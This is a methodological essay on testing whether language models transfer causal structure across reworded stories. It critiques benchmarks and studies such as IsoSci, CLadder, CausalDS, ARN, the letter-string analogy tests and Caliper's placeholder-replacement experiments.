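An evaluator can avoid the dispute over solution steps by matching the whole causal model, the observed facts and the question. If only the names differ, any valid way of solving one task also solves the other. This isn't true of the gas and acid questions, because renaming can't turn a multiplication into a logarithm. If the evaluator changes the numbers or the observed facts in one story to prevent copying, the tasks still share a causal graph and method but not every calculation, so the evaluator has to check their difficulty separately.

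### Difficulty, length and background knowledge

IsoSci's judges rated whether the two problems in a pair were equally difficult, but their ratings were opinions. A more direct check is to have people, or language models that aren't part of the test, solve both problems. Using the tested models would be circular, because keeping only the pairs on which they scored equally would remove the differences the test was supposed to find.

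Another difference within IsoSci pairs is that most originals come from public benchmarks that a language model may have seen in training, while the partners were new. This could make the originals easier for reasons unrelated to their science. Abdaljalil and colleagues found a hint of a difference in the other direction, which they take as a possible sign that the originals are slightly harder.

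Equal length is easier to check but doesn't imply equal difficulty. The gas and acid questions are each about 20 words long. Two stories written from the same template have nearly the same number of words, but language models read text in tokens, which are often parts of words. "Gender" may be a single token and "qixy" several, so evaluators should count tokens as well. Padding the shorter story is risky. When Dettki and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to their prompts, many models showed less explaining away, although letting them reason step by step largely reversed the change.

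Using separate knowledge for each of two matched problems matters most when the test does not supply that knowledge. IsoSci requires the solver to recall formulas, so any overlap in the knowledge needed spoils the comparison. Its printed examples include such an overlap. One question, labeled as physics, is about people's oxygen intake, and another, labeled as chemistry, is about the concentration of salt solutions. In both, the solver must find the probability that a sample average falls within a given range, which takes the same statistics and no physics or chemistry.

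CLadder supplies the probabilities and causal links in the prompt, so a solver must know how to reason about causes but doesn't need any facts about kidney stones or admissions. Missing facts therefore can't explain a difference in accuracy between its stories, though beliefs about the topic might.

The salt question also has the wrong answer printed beside it. Its average is 0.850, its standard deviation is 0.042 and its sample size is 36, so the standard error is 0.042 / 6 = 0.007. The range from 0.836 to 0.859 runs from 2 standard errors below the average to about 1.29 above it, so the probability is about 0.878. The printed answer is 0.6247, the same as for the oxygen question, where it is correct. A language model that solved both problems would have its salt answer marked wrong, and this would look like a gap in its knowledge of chemistry. A generator that computes each answer from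 the causal model avoids this kind of mistake if its code is correct and the story gives the same numbers.

### When language models judge the match

None of IsoSci's 12 scores rated whether the printed answers were correct. The three judges had to report whether the answer seemed right, but the acceptance rule doesn't use those reports. The judges also read Claude's own explanation of why the problems matched before scoring them. A persuasive explanation could lead all three to overlook the same flaw, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent readings would be.

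Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the writer and one of the judges, so its scores may have been biased toward its own work. Under a rule based on the lowest score, one inflated score does little harm because either of the other judges can still reject the pair. To test for this bias, Abdaljalil and colleagues removed Claude's scores, and they report that one of the 144 pairs then failed. That can't happen under the stated rule, because removing a score can't lower the minimum. Averaging the scores could produce the reported result, and 3.5 would be a more natural cutoff for an average. If the researchers did use an average, one inflated score could have helped weak pairs pass.

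The later tests excluded Anthropic's models because Claude had written the partner problems, but they included GPT-4o-mini, which was also a judge, and a version of DeepSeek-V3. A judge may be more likely to accept problems it finds clear, which could give it a small advantage when it is later tested on them.

Language models may also judge structure poorly even when there is no story around it. *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure* (2026) reports that models could tell different graphs apart but usually failed to recognize two copies of the same graph with relabeled points. A judge with this weakness would reject good matches, which would make the test smaller but not invalid. But if the judge approves pairs because their descriptions sound alike, it will also accept bad matches.

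A program can reliably compare formal structures. *ORGEval* (2025) does this for optimization problems by turning each into a graph and testing whether the graphs are identical apart from their labels. Causal models as small as CLadder's are easy to compare this way, since four variables can be matched to four others in only 24 ways. This comparison doesn't check whether a story conveys the intended graph, so a person still has to read the text.

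*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) is a benchmark that combines a formal causal model with stories written by a language model. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, irrigation erodes the soil, and the soil's permeability affects both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy must have no direct effect on erosion, but readers would probably have assumed one if the story had called it a "soil protection subsidy". Leban and colleagues call such unintended implications accidental edges.

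A language model names the variables in response to one prompt and checks every pair in response to another, including pairs that the graph leaves unconnected. If a name suggests a link that isn't in the graph or hides one that is, the model tries again. It then writes the story, and a further check covers missing variables, missing links and reversed arrows. Finding suitable names was much harder than writing the story. In the first batch of 895 attempts, 146 failed at the naming stage and only five at the story stage.

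Kimi K2.5 both wrote and checked the stories in that batch, so Leban and colleagues also tested them on other models. They gave 17 of the finished stories to 12 language models and asked for the causal graph, running each test three times. The models recovered the graph perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts. In three of the six failures, one model refused on safety grounds. The other three came from models that recovered the same graph in their other runs.

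This is better evidence than a judge's rating, because the readers had to reconstruct the graph without seeing the intended answer. But it covers only a small share of the benchmark's 953 scenes, and in five of the 17 stories the models had to find the links but not their direction. The story check also forces a rewrite when a link is missing, but only gives a warning when the story adds an unintended direct effect.

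The same method could check a matched pair. Several readers would each see one of the two stories and draw its graph, and a program would compare the drawings. To check the rest of the causal model, the readers would also need to write down the probabilities and the rule for combining causes. Leban and colleagues describe a related generator, CauSim, that makes a similar check by translating each story back into a working causal model. If the economy and weather stories passed this check, the evaluator could rule out a difference in what the stories state, though one might still be harder to read or clash more with the reader's beliefs.

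## Which comparison conditions separate structure from wording?

When two stories share a causal structure, the evaluator has to decide what the model reads before the target question and what to compare its score with. Suppose the target is the weather story, in which high ozone and low air pressure each cause low humidity. The model is told that the humidity is low and asked whether learning that the air pressure is also low makes high ozone more likely, less likely, or neither. The correct answer is "less likely", because the probability of high ozone falls from 0.66 to 0.54.

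Before asking this, the evaluator can show the model a solved example (the source) or nothing. The source can have the target's causal structure or a different one, and it can use the target's vocabulary or a new one. The table gives a source story for each combination. Each story ends with the same kind of question as the target, and the answer is "less likely" when two causes share an effect and "no change" when one cause has two effects. The predictions are relative to the model's score with no source.

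| Source | Example | If the model transfers structure | If it matches words | If it benefits from practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Target question alone | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| Same structure, new wording | Low interest rates and high trade deficits each cause low savings | Higher | No change | Higher |
| Same structure, target's wording | High ozone and low air pressure each cause thick haze | Higher | Higher | Higher |
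| Different structure, target's wording | Thick haze causes both high ozone and low air pressure | No change | Lower | Higher |
| Different structure, new wording | Low savings cause both low interest rates and high trade deficits | No change | No change | Higher |

A model that matches words copies the answer from any source that resembles the target. Copying helps after the first haze story and hurts after the second. If a model benefits from practice, any solved example helps it, for instance by showing which answers the evaluator accepts.

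A model might also copy the last answer it saw regardless of the wording, which would raise its score after both same-structure sources and look like transfer. To tell copying from transfer, the evaluator can vary the source questions so that each answer is equally common under both structures. For example, in the economy story, learning that trade deficits are normal makes low interest rates more likely, not less. Copying then raises the score whenever the source and target have the same answer, whatever their structures.

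### Why compare with a non-matching source?

Suppose a model answers 50% of the weather questions correctly with no source story, 62% after a newly worded story with a different structure, and 67% after a newly worded story with the same structure. The matching story raises accuracy by 17 points over no story, but the story with a different structure raises it by 12, so at most five points reflect the shared structure.

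Gains like the 12 points do occur. *Relevant or Random* (2024) compared relevant and random examples that language models wrote for themselves before solving a problem. The random examples helped about as much, and sometimes more. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, random examples about biology gave a 4% boost. Correctness mattered most, so an evaluator comparing two sources should check that both contain correct solutions and are equally long.

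The condition with no source is still useful because a bad example can lower the model's score. If the model scores 60% with no source, 60% after a matching story and 52% after a non-matching one, the eight-point difference between the stories comes entirely from the non-matching story lowering the score. In *ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023), solved examples of story analogies made GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 worse at recognizing analogies between stories that looked alike, though better at recognizing those between stories that looked different.

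### Hints, swapped roles and order

The evaluator can separate a model's ability to find the earlier example from its ability to apply it by running each condition with and without a hint to use that example. The hint should also accompany the non-matching stories. A model that then answers "no change" to the weather question is following the hint without checking whether the example fits.

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) informally tested whether stories and hints helped GPT-3 solve the radiation problem. Without a story, GPT-3 suggested injecting a radiation source into the tumor. After reading about the general and the fortress, it proposed converging rays. When two irrelevant stories accompanied the fortress story, it suggested the injection again, but with a hint to consider the earlier stories, it returned to converging rays.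 People show the same pattern. Each result comes from a single session, so we can't tell how often it would recur.

Swapping roles tests whether a model pairs variables by name. The source might state that high ozone and low humidity each cause low air pressure. It still has two causes and one effect, but humidity is now a cause and air pressure is the effect. A model that carried those roles into the target by name would treat low air pressure as an effect that has just appeared, and therefore as evidence for both of its causes. It would answer that high ozone is now more likely, up from 0.50 to 0.54. The right answer is still "less likely", because air pressure is the rival cause in the target.

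The order of the options matters as well. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 18 problems in which it had to decide which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. It was right on all 18 when the correct story came first, but on only 13 when that story came second, so a test that always put the correct story first would have missed the five errors. People scored 78% either way.

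### Why the same answer in every story isn't enough

If two stories share an entire causal model and question, a language model that uses the causal structure must give the same answer to both. But a language model that has learned from a template to always answer "less likely" will also give matching answers, so renaming the variables can't expose this shortcut.

A foil that keeps the names but changes the right answer can expose a model's reliance on wording. In the weather story, high ozone and low air pressure both cause low humidity. Reversing both arrows makes low humidity a cause of the other two. Suppose that humidity is low half the time, and that high ozone and low pressure each have a probability of 0.8 when it is low and 0.1 when it isn't. Once a forecaster knows that humidity is low, the probability of high ozone is 0.8, and a report about air pressure doesn't change it.

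The table gives the probability of high ozone before and after the forecaster learns that the air pressure is low.

| What the forecaster knows about humidity | Ozone and pressure affect humidity | Humidity affects ozone and pressure |
|---|---|---|
| It is low | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
| Nothing | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.45 → 0.72 |

In both rows, the story and its foil have different right answers. A model that ignores the direction of the arrows will give the same answer to both, so it can get at most one right. If the evaluator gives credit only for getting both right, the model will score zero.

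"High ozone causes low humidity" and its reverse use nearly the same words in a different order, so the wording reveals little about the structure. Any sentences explaining how the causes work must change, though, and one direction may sound more plausible. To keep plausibility from favoring one structure, the evaluator can write half of the original stories with two causes and half with two effects, then reverse them all. Using both structures as sources also helps because *Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026) found that models' transfer differed between them.

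Reversing only one arrow turns the common cause into a chain, for which the answer is also "no change" once the humidity is known, so this foil can't show whether a model distinguishes the two structures. That takes a question about an intervention, as explained earlier.

### Checking whether the source matters at all

Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) used an unusually wide range of controls in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, although their task wasn't causal. A typical question pairs "square" with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C. The participant must then say what goes with "oval", and the intended answer is c c. Musker and colleagues gave such questions to 132 students and several models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 405B. None of these three models did significantly worse than the students on the basic version.

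But when the researchers deleted the words and left only the letters, the students and GPT-4 still gave the intended answer about 90% of the time, and Claude 3 about 80%. A good score on the basic version is therefore weak evidence that the students or models transferred a relation from the words.

Another version made the words essential. It paired "torso" with V, "shirt" with V # V, "foot" with Z and "head" with M, along with two other garments, and asked about "hat". The answer is M # M, because a hat goes on a head as a shirt goes on a torso. The letters alone leave four reasonable answers, so someone who ignored the words would be right about 25% of the time. The students and Claude 3 scored about 70%. GPT-4 and Llama, which had looked as capable as people when the letters were enough to find the answer, scored about 35%.

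Musker and colleagues also replaced the words with unrelated ones, such as "banana" and "fireplace". Compared with the basic version, scores fell by about 15 points for students, 50 for Claude 3 and 60 for GPT-4, though only eight students saw this version. Both models could have ignored the words and used the letters, as they did when there were no words. Their drops illustrate how a non-matching source can lower a score, since it may distract a model from a method it can already use.

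Changing the order of the examples also hurt the models, but not the students. None of the other ordering checks had this effect to the same degree, so a transfer test should present both its examples and its answers in several orders.

### Story analogies

Webb and colleagues also gave GPT-3 and 54 students the stories by Gentner and colleagues. Each of the 18 original stories comes with a near pair and a far pair of candidate stories, and only one candidate in each pair keeps the original's causal structure. For the story about Karla the hawk, the near pair is about an eagle and the far pair is about two countries. In the wrong far story, one country sells its neighbor a computer to buy peace, and the neighbor later attacks with missiles that the computer guides. Since the two candidates in a pair share their characters and many of their events, neither GPT-3 nor the students can identify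 the right one by its topic.

GPT-3 did significantly better than chance on the near pairs (p = 0.0039) but not on the far pairs (p = 0.065). Those p-values correspond to 27 and 24 correct answers out of 36. A difference of three answers is weak evidence that far analogies are harder for GPT-3. The test also treats the two orders of each story as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Students clearly outperformed GPT-3, and 15 of the 54 made no errors.

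GPT-4 was right on 27 of the 36 far comparisons in Webb and colleagues' data, and on 31 when Lewis and Mitchell repeated the test. Lewis and Mitchell then noticed that a model could choose the correct analogy by matching the order of the sentences. In one original story, a mule suspects that some pears are rotten, wants to find out, and is disappointed because it can't reach them. In the correct analogy, a girl suspects that some records are bad, wants to find out, and is disappointed because she can't afford them. The two stories match almost sentence for sentence. In the wrong candidate, the girl wants the records, can't afford them, and only then decides that they are probably boring. This changes both the causal structure and the order of the sentences.

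The fall in GPT-4's accuracy from 86% to 72%, described earlier, occurred when Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the correct stories to remove this resemblance. With only 18 stories, they couldn't establish that GPT-4's accuracy fell more than people's did. They also left the wrong candidates unchanged, which may have made those look more like the original than the correct ones did. Rewriting both candidates to the same degree would be a fairer test.

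### Near and far analogies in ARN

Sourati and colleagues built ARN, a larger test that varies the surface of the right and wrong answers separately. Each of its 1,096 items contains a short story and two candidate answers. The right answer illustrates the same proverb as the story, such as "no pain, no gain". Sharing a proverb is a looser match than sharing a causal graph, since two stories can have the same moral but different causes and effects.

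A near candidate resembles the story in features such as characters, setting and actions, and a far candidate doesn't. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each combination. "Similarity alone" means choosing the candidate whose embedding is closer to the story's. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Similarity alone | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
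| Near | Far | 84.3 | 94.0 | 98.6 |
| Near | Near | 71.5 | 92.5 | 97.2 |
| Far | Far | 12.6 | 57.1 | 96.8 |
| Far | Near | 1.0 | 29.1 | 91.4 |

GPT-4 scored 29.1%, choosing the similar-looking wrong answer in most cases. A model that couldn't recognize the moral and had no preference for similar stories would score about 50%, so GPT-4's lower score suggests that it preferred similar stories. The figures for people come from two research assistants who answered 120 items.

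The 1.0% for similarity results partly from how Sourati and colleagues built the test. For each far analogy, they used the same embedding model to find the least similar story with the right proverb. This also makes the items with two far candidates less balanced than they appear, because the wrong candidate usually resembles the story more than the right one. GPT-4 must have used something besides this kind of similarity to reach 57.1% on those items.

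The near analogies have a different weakness. GPT-3.5 drafted them and the researchers edited them, whereas the wrong answers came from a collection of stories written by crowdworkers. A model could do well on these items by recognizing machine-written prose.

High scores on the hardest items can be misleading too. A rule that always chose the less similar candidate would score 99% on them, but only about 58% on the whole test. UnifiedQA-11B, an older question-answering model, scored 74.6% on the hardest items and only 60.7% on the easiest, which would be odd for a model that relied on structure. An evaluator needs scores for all four combinations to detect this kind of reversal.

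More recent models show a similar gap. Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-Derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, gave Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B lists of the events in ARN's stories. Qwen scored 52% on both near and far analogies when it answered directly. Step-by-step reasoning raised its near score to 79% but lowered its far score to 42%, so it improved only on the items where surface similarity helps. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama scored about 75% on near analogies and 41% on far ones, almost the same as without it. Both models are small, and the leading systems of late 2026 may do much better.

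Larger models have scored well on other analogy questions. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports accuracies between 83% and 91%, with Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-R1 scoring highest. These results don't show that the gap has closed, because overall accuracy doesn't measure how a model performs when the wrong answer looks more familiar than the right one.

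### Does a new surface add a new demand?

Researchers have also disagreed about what it means when a model fails on an unfamiliar surface. Much of the argument concerns letter puzzles. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, what should i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell changed the alphabet and printed the new one in the prompt. If b and u trade places, for example, a u c d becomes four consecutive letters. Other versions replaced the letters with symbols. Across all the alphabets, people solved 75% of the simplest problems, compared with 49% for GPT-3, 45% for GPT-4 and 35% for GPT-3.5. People's accuracy stayed fairly constant as the alphabet changed, but the models' fell, especially with symbols. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models often relied on similarity to their training data.

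Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet also requires the model to count to find each letter's position in the list, and that language models are bad at counting. On 120 problems, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code performed about as well as people, typically using the code to look up the letters' positions. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people.

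Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the puzzles require counting, because a solver needs to know only which letter comes next, not its position in the alphabet. They had tested the models on this separately, and GPT-4 always named the next letter or symbol correctly, even for letters that had moved.

The success with code is inconclusive. The code may have helped by replacing letters with their positions, which gives an unfamiliar puzzle a familiar surface, such as 5 6 7 8 becoming 5 6 7 9. GPT-4 could also reason at length before answering when it had code, but was asked to give only the answer when it didn't. Testing it with step-by-step reasoning but no code would show how much of the improvement came from the reasoning.

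Lewis and Mitchell also found a drop in accuracy that counting can't explain. They gave GPT-4 grids of numbers with one entry missing. Its accuracy was 81% on the original grids and 79% when symbols replaced the digits, but 48% when the blank could be anywhere instead of always in the bottom-right corner. People scored between 70% and 77% on all three versions. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions when asked, so it seems to have understood the layout. However, filling a gap in the middle may be harder than continuing a pattern for a model that generates text from left to right, which would be an extra difficulty that people don't face.

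Lewis and Mitchell's questions about the next letter are comprehension checks, a method they took from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). That study changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks, including addition, which it tested in other bases. In base 9, for instance, 27 + 62 = 100. The comprehension check for addition asks which number follows a given one, such as 20 after 18. A model that fails the check may not have understood the new rule, so its wrong sums are weak evidence about its ability to add.

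GPT-4 usually passed the checks but still did substantially worse on most of the altered tasks, as did GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2. All four usually did better than chance, so Wu and colleagues argue that the models combined some general skill with procedures that worked only under the usual rules.

Passing a check doesn't prove that the altered task is as easy as the original. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 has an extra digit and that sums in base 9 tend to be longer. A check may also test only one step of a longer task. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 74% of the time.

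Some evidence suggests that familiarity affects performance separately from difficulty. The models added better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap with base 10, but the gap remained substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16.

An evaluator can check whether a model understands a reworded causal story by asking it which variables affect which, and which state of each counts as present. Using a separate prompt keeps this check from acting as a hint. If the model passes but still gets the causal question wrong, the unfamiliar terms may be hard to keep track of during a longer calculation. To test this, the evaluator can ask an equally long question that uses the same terms but needs no causal reasoning, such as finding and adding several numbers from the story. If rewording lowers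 accuracy on both questions by the same amount, the terms are probably the problem. If it lowers accuracy only on the causal question, the model probably relied on the original wording to reason about the causes.

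## What happens when familiar names are replaced by placeholders?

The simplest way to give a causal question a new surface is to replace its names with placeholders, so that "smoking" becomes X1 and "cancer" becomes X2, and leave the rest unchanged. The name gap is a model's accuracy with the original names minus its accuracy with the placeholders. A large gap may mean the model was relying on associations between smoking and cancer that it learned in training. It may also mean the placeholders made the question harder to follow or removed a fact needed to answer it.

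In *Caliper* (June 2026), Yu and Zhou measured the gap for 14 language models. They conclude that the models show little evidence of reasoning from causal structure once the familiar names are removed. The gaps are often large, but several of their arguments for this conclusion fail.

### How Caliper replaces the names

Caliper takes the variable names supplied with each CLadder question, numbers them in order of appearance, and replaces them and their plurals with X1, X2 and so on. It replaces longer names first, so that "tar deposit" becomes a single placeholder. It leaves the probabilities unchanged, along with words such as "increase" and "chance".

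Replacing the names doesn't change the graph, probabilities, query or correct answer. Yu and Zhou argue that a model reasoning only from the graph, probabilities and query must therefore give the same answer to both versions. If so, a changed answer would show that the model was responding to the names.

The argument holds for the causal model, but a language model receives only the text. In Caliper's formal definition, the benchmark's generator writes each question again with the new names. The procedure Yu and Zhou describe instead replaces words in the finished text, which can make a sentence ungrammatical.

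The tests also included two multiple-choice benchmarks. CRASS has questions about what would have happened if something had been different, and e-CARE has questions about everyday causes and effects. Neither comes with a list of variables, so Caliper replaces every noun in the premise, question and answer options with a placeholder.

Five of the models are small, with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. The other nine have at least 70 billion and include Llama-4-Maverick, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max. In the main tests, all the models had to answer without writing out any working. Yu and Zhou used 1,500 CLadder questions with commonsense stories, 500 from each of Pearl's three levels. They also used all 274 CRASS questions and 1,000 from e-CARE.

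### How large is the gap?

The table gives average accuracy in percent and the gap in percentage points.

| Test | Models | Original names | Placeholders | Name gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, observing | 5 small | 50.8 | 51.2 | −0.4 |
| CLadder, intervening | 5 small | 61.8 | 54.2 | 7.6 |
| CLadder, imagining otherwise | 5 small | 56.0 | 53.4 | 2.7 |
| CLadder, intervening | 9 large | 64.2 | 57.5 | 6.7 |
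| CRASS | 4 small | 74.8 | 47.8 | 27.0 |
| CRASS | 9 large | 91.6 | 62.0 | 29.6 |
| e-CARE | 4 small | 68.3 | 57.2 | 11.1 |
| e-CARE | 9 large | 81.1 | 63.0 | 18.1 |

The gap in scores between familiar names and placeholders was not consistently smaller for larger models. On CLadder's intervention questions, it was 10.2 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 5.0 for Qwen3-Max. Hermes-3-405B was the only model that did better with placeholders, scoring 66.8% against 66.0% with familiar names.

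The small-model averages for CRASS and e-CARE leave out Qwen2.5-7B, which chose the same option every time. Yu and Zhou call this an intrinsic limitation of some models of its size. However, the same model got about 84% on CRASS when Yu (2026) scored the options differently in *Vernier*, a follow-up to *Caliper*. The failure therefore probably came from *Caliper*'s scoring.

Among the intervention questions, the gap was largest for those asking whether one thing increases the chance of another. The small models' accuracy on these fell from 72.0% to 61.3%. Yu and Zhou point out that such questions are the closest to claims a model could have memorized, such as "smoking causes cancer". The gap was 4.8 points for questions about which variables to adjust for and 7.7 points for questions about misleading correlations created by a common effect, but there were only 26 questions of the second type.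 All four types of counterfactual question had gaps between 2.1 and 3.2 points.

The gap also varied by story, from 21.3 points for vaccines to −8.8 for water, with smoking at 12.1. Yu and Zhou argue that it is largest where people hold strong beliefs about the causes, which would be good evidence that the models rely on such beliefs. But the gap was 18.5 points for penguins and −1.7 for taxes, and it is hard to see why people would hold stronger beliefs about penguins than about taxes. The 500 intervention questions also cover many stories, so each story's gap may rest on only a dozen or two questions, and the most extreme gaps are partly due to chance.

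### When accuracy has no room to fall

Yu and Zhou use observation questions, where accuracy showed no gap between original names and placeholders, as a control. They argue that if placeholders simply made questions harder, accuracy should have dropped on every kind of question. But the small models scored 50.8% on observation questions with the original names, and guessing yes or no would score about 50%, so their accuracy had almost no room to drop.

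This is a floor effect, and it also affects comparisons between the other two levels. With the original names, the models were 11.8 points above guessing on intervention questions and lost 7.6 of them. On counterfactual questions they were only 6.0 points above guessing and lost 2.7. The difference between the two gaps therefore says little about which kind of reasoning depends more on names. (A low starting score doesn't explain everything. One type of counterfactual question started at 60.6% and lost only 2.8 points.)

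A second control has the same problem. Yu and Zhou replaced the names in CLadder's invented-word questions, where prior knowledge can't help a model, and found an average gap of almost exactly zero. But Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" to every intervention question in that set, and Mistral-7B answered "yes" to 92% of them. The other three models varied their answers but scored near chance. Replacing "ziblo" with X1 could hardly have made these results worse, even if X1 is harder to reason about.

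Testing whether placeholders themselves make questions harder requires questions that the model can already answer and whose names don't help. Yu tried something close to this with logic puzzles, replacing the names of the objects to be put in order with placeholders. Beliefs about causes don't help solve these puzzles, but Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy still fell from 74% to 65%. The 14-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%. These figures are rough because they come from 100 puzzles, but they suggest that placeholders can hurt a small model for reasons unrelated to causal knowledge.

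Floor effects can also make weak models look robust. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) replaced names of people, places and other entities in 11 benchmarks, most of which were not about causes. Qwen2.5-72B lost 6.9 points on average, and the much weaker Teuken-7B lost 2.3. The researchers suggest that capable models rely more on specific names. But Teuken-7B scored zero on one benchmark and almost zero on another before any names changed, so its scores on those two could barely fall, if at all.

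Yu and Zhou also compared the models' confidence before and after the replacement. On intervention questions, confidence fell two to five times as much when a correct answer became wrong as when it stayed correct. They take this as evidence that the replacement did not simply disturb the answers at random. But a yes-or-no answer can change only by passing the point where the model is evenly split between yes and no, so even a random disturbance would tend to leave changed answers with low confidence.

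### Broken sentences

One CLadder question asks whether drinking coffee makes an alarm more likely to ring, given that it rings for 42% of people who do not drink coffee and 66% of those who do. Caliper's list of names includes "drinking" but not "drink", so the percentages are still given for people who "drink coffee", while the question becomes "Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?"

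The reader now has to guess that "X2 coffee" means drinking coffee. Qwen2.5-14B answered the original correctly with full confidence, then got the new version wrong with 0.547 confidence. Few people believe that coffee sets off alarms, so the model probably based its original "yes" on the numbers. It seems to have been using the information in the question until the replacement garbled it.

The other two examples that Yu and Zhou print have faults too. In one, "having a sister" becomes "X3 a sister". In the other, freckles become X3 in the numbers, but the printed question is about X2, which stands for "treatment". They chose the three examples because the model's confidence fell most on them, which suggests that broken sentences may account for some of the largest effects.

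Yu and Zhou acknowledge the awkward grammar but argue that it can't be the main cause, because the gap appears for some levels, question types and stories but not others. The floor effects weaken this argument, and broken sentences may also be more common in some question types. The coffee question has its cause in the "-ing" form, as do "Will drinking coffee..." questions, while an observation question such as "Is the alarm more likely to ring than not?" has no such phrase. Yu and Zhou could settle this by counting the broken sentences and recalculating the gap without them.

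Replacing names can also leave clues to the originals. In a question printed by Yu, a husband may or may not set an alarm, which may or may not ring. The placeholder version uses X3 in both "X3 set by X2" and "ringing X3". Like "alarm" in the original, X3 is used for two variables, setting and ringing, which a reader can tell apart only because the words "set" and "ringing" remain. From those words, a model might well guess that X3 is an alarm.

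### When a placeholder deletes a premise

Some questions can't be answered once placeholders replace the names, even if the sentences still read well. Suppose someone drops a vase on the pavement, and the question is whether it breaks. The answer is probably yes, but for a cushion it would be no. Replacing the nouns turns both questions into "Someone drops an X1 on the X2. Does it break?" No reader could get both right, because the answer depends on which object was dropped, and the placeholder removes that information.

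If replacing names with placeholders turns two questions with different right answers into the same text, the replacement has deleted a premise. If every question that could have produced the text has the same right answer, the task is intact, though it may be harder.

Deußer and colleagues give a clear example of placeholders deleting information needed to answer a question. In the original question, the euro went from $1.36 to $1.40, and the model had to say what happened to it. Their software replaced both prices with labels, leaving no way to tell whether the euro had gone up or down. The model answered the original question correctly but chose the wrong direction after the replacement.

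Another of their examples is a question about what causes a solar eclipse, with labels replacing "Earth" and "Sun" but not "Moon". A reader who knows about eclipses can still pick the option in which the Moon blocks one body from the other. The model chose a different option. Here the replacement leaves the premise intact, but the reader has to work out what the labels refer to.

CRASS and e-CARE test everyday knowledge, much of which depends on what the nouns refer to. Replacing every noun with a placeholder probably removes information needed to answer many of the questions, though the verbs and adjectives sometimes leave enough. The 29.6-point gap on CRASS therefore reflects both questions that became harder and questions that became unanswerable, in unknown proportions. The models' 62% could be close to the best score possible with placeholders.

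Yu and Zhou found that correct answers were more likely to become wrong when a question had more nouns to replace. On e-CARE, 21% of correct answers became wrong for questions with at most two nouns, compared with 37% for questions with eight or more. They suggest that replacing each extra noun removes another memorized association. The same pattern would appear if the replacements removed premises needed to answer the question.

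Replacing the names in a CLadder question with placeholders should not change the correct answer, because the question normally states the causal arrows and numbers that determine it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) calls the benchmark closed for this reason.

Yet none of the three examples in Caliper's appendix states which variables affect which, and neither does the full prompt that Yu prints. If the models didn't see that information either, the placeholders removed a premise from CLadder too. In the freckles question, for example, 30% of patients not assigned a drug have freckles, compared with 29% of those assigned it, and 18% of the first group take the drug, compared with 59% of the second. If assignment affects freckles only by changing who takes the drug, the effect of taking it is (0.29 − 0.30) / (0.59 − 0.18), or about −0.02, so the drug does not increase the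 chance of freckles. Words such as "assigned" and "drug treatment" suggest that this assumption holds, and replacing them with X1 and X2 removes that clue.

### Do better prompts close the gap?

Yu and Zhou tested three other prompts with the small models on intervention questions. The first had the model list the arrows, write down the intervention and then answer. It reduced the average gap from 7.0 to 3.8 points, but mostly by lowering accuracy with the original names, from 62.6% to 57.2%. Accuracy with placeholders also fell, from 55.6% to 53.4%, so the smaller gap was not an improvement.

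The second prompt showed the model five solved questions with familiar names before the target. The average gap fell to 1.4 points, again largely because several models got worse on the original questions. The exception was Qwen2.5-14B, whose accuracy with placeholders rose from below 60% to 72.2%, higher than its original score with familiar names. This resembles transfer, since the examples had familiar names and the targets did not. But all five examples were intervention questions, and there was no comparison with examples of a different structure, so the model may instead have learned which numbers to compare, or to say "no" more often.

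The third prompt asked for step-by-step causal reasoning and produced no usable answer 48% of the time on average. Yu and Zhou conclude that the method doesn't carry over to models of this size. But they allowed only 256 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together. The first prompt had a limit of 512 and failed to produce an answer only 3.4% of the time, so the shorter limit probably caused many of the third prompt's failures by cutting responses off.

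Yu and Zhou also tested DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering. Its gaps were 3.2 points on CLadder, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE, all smaller than the averages for the large models without reasoning. About a fifth of its outputs had no usable answer, but the gaps remained positive when they excluded those outputs.

Forcing an immediate answer greatly lowers scores on CLadder, where many questions require arithmetic. Clarke and colleagues ran GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, on newly generated questions, and it scored 81.4% without reasoning and 94.7% with it. Yu and Zhou limit their claim to standard prompts without examples, and they tested no proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

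### Why did invented words seem harmless before?

Clarke and colleagues report that CLadder replaced nouns with nonsense words in 2023 and found essentially no change in performance. That comparison differs in several ways from the one that showed a 7.6-point gap, so the two results may not conflict.

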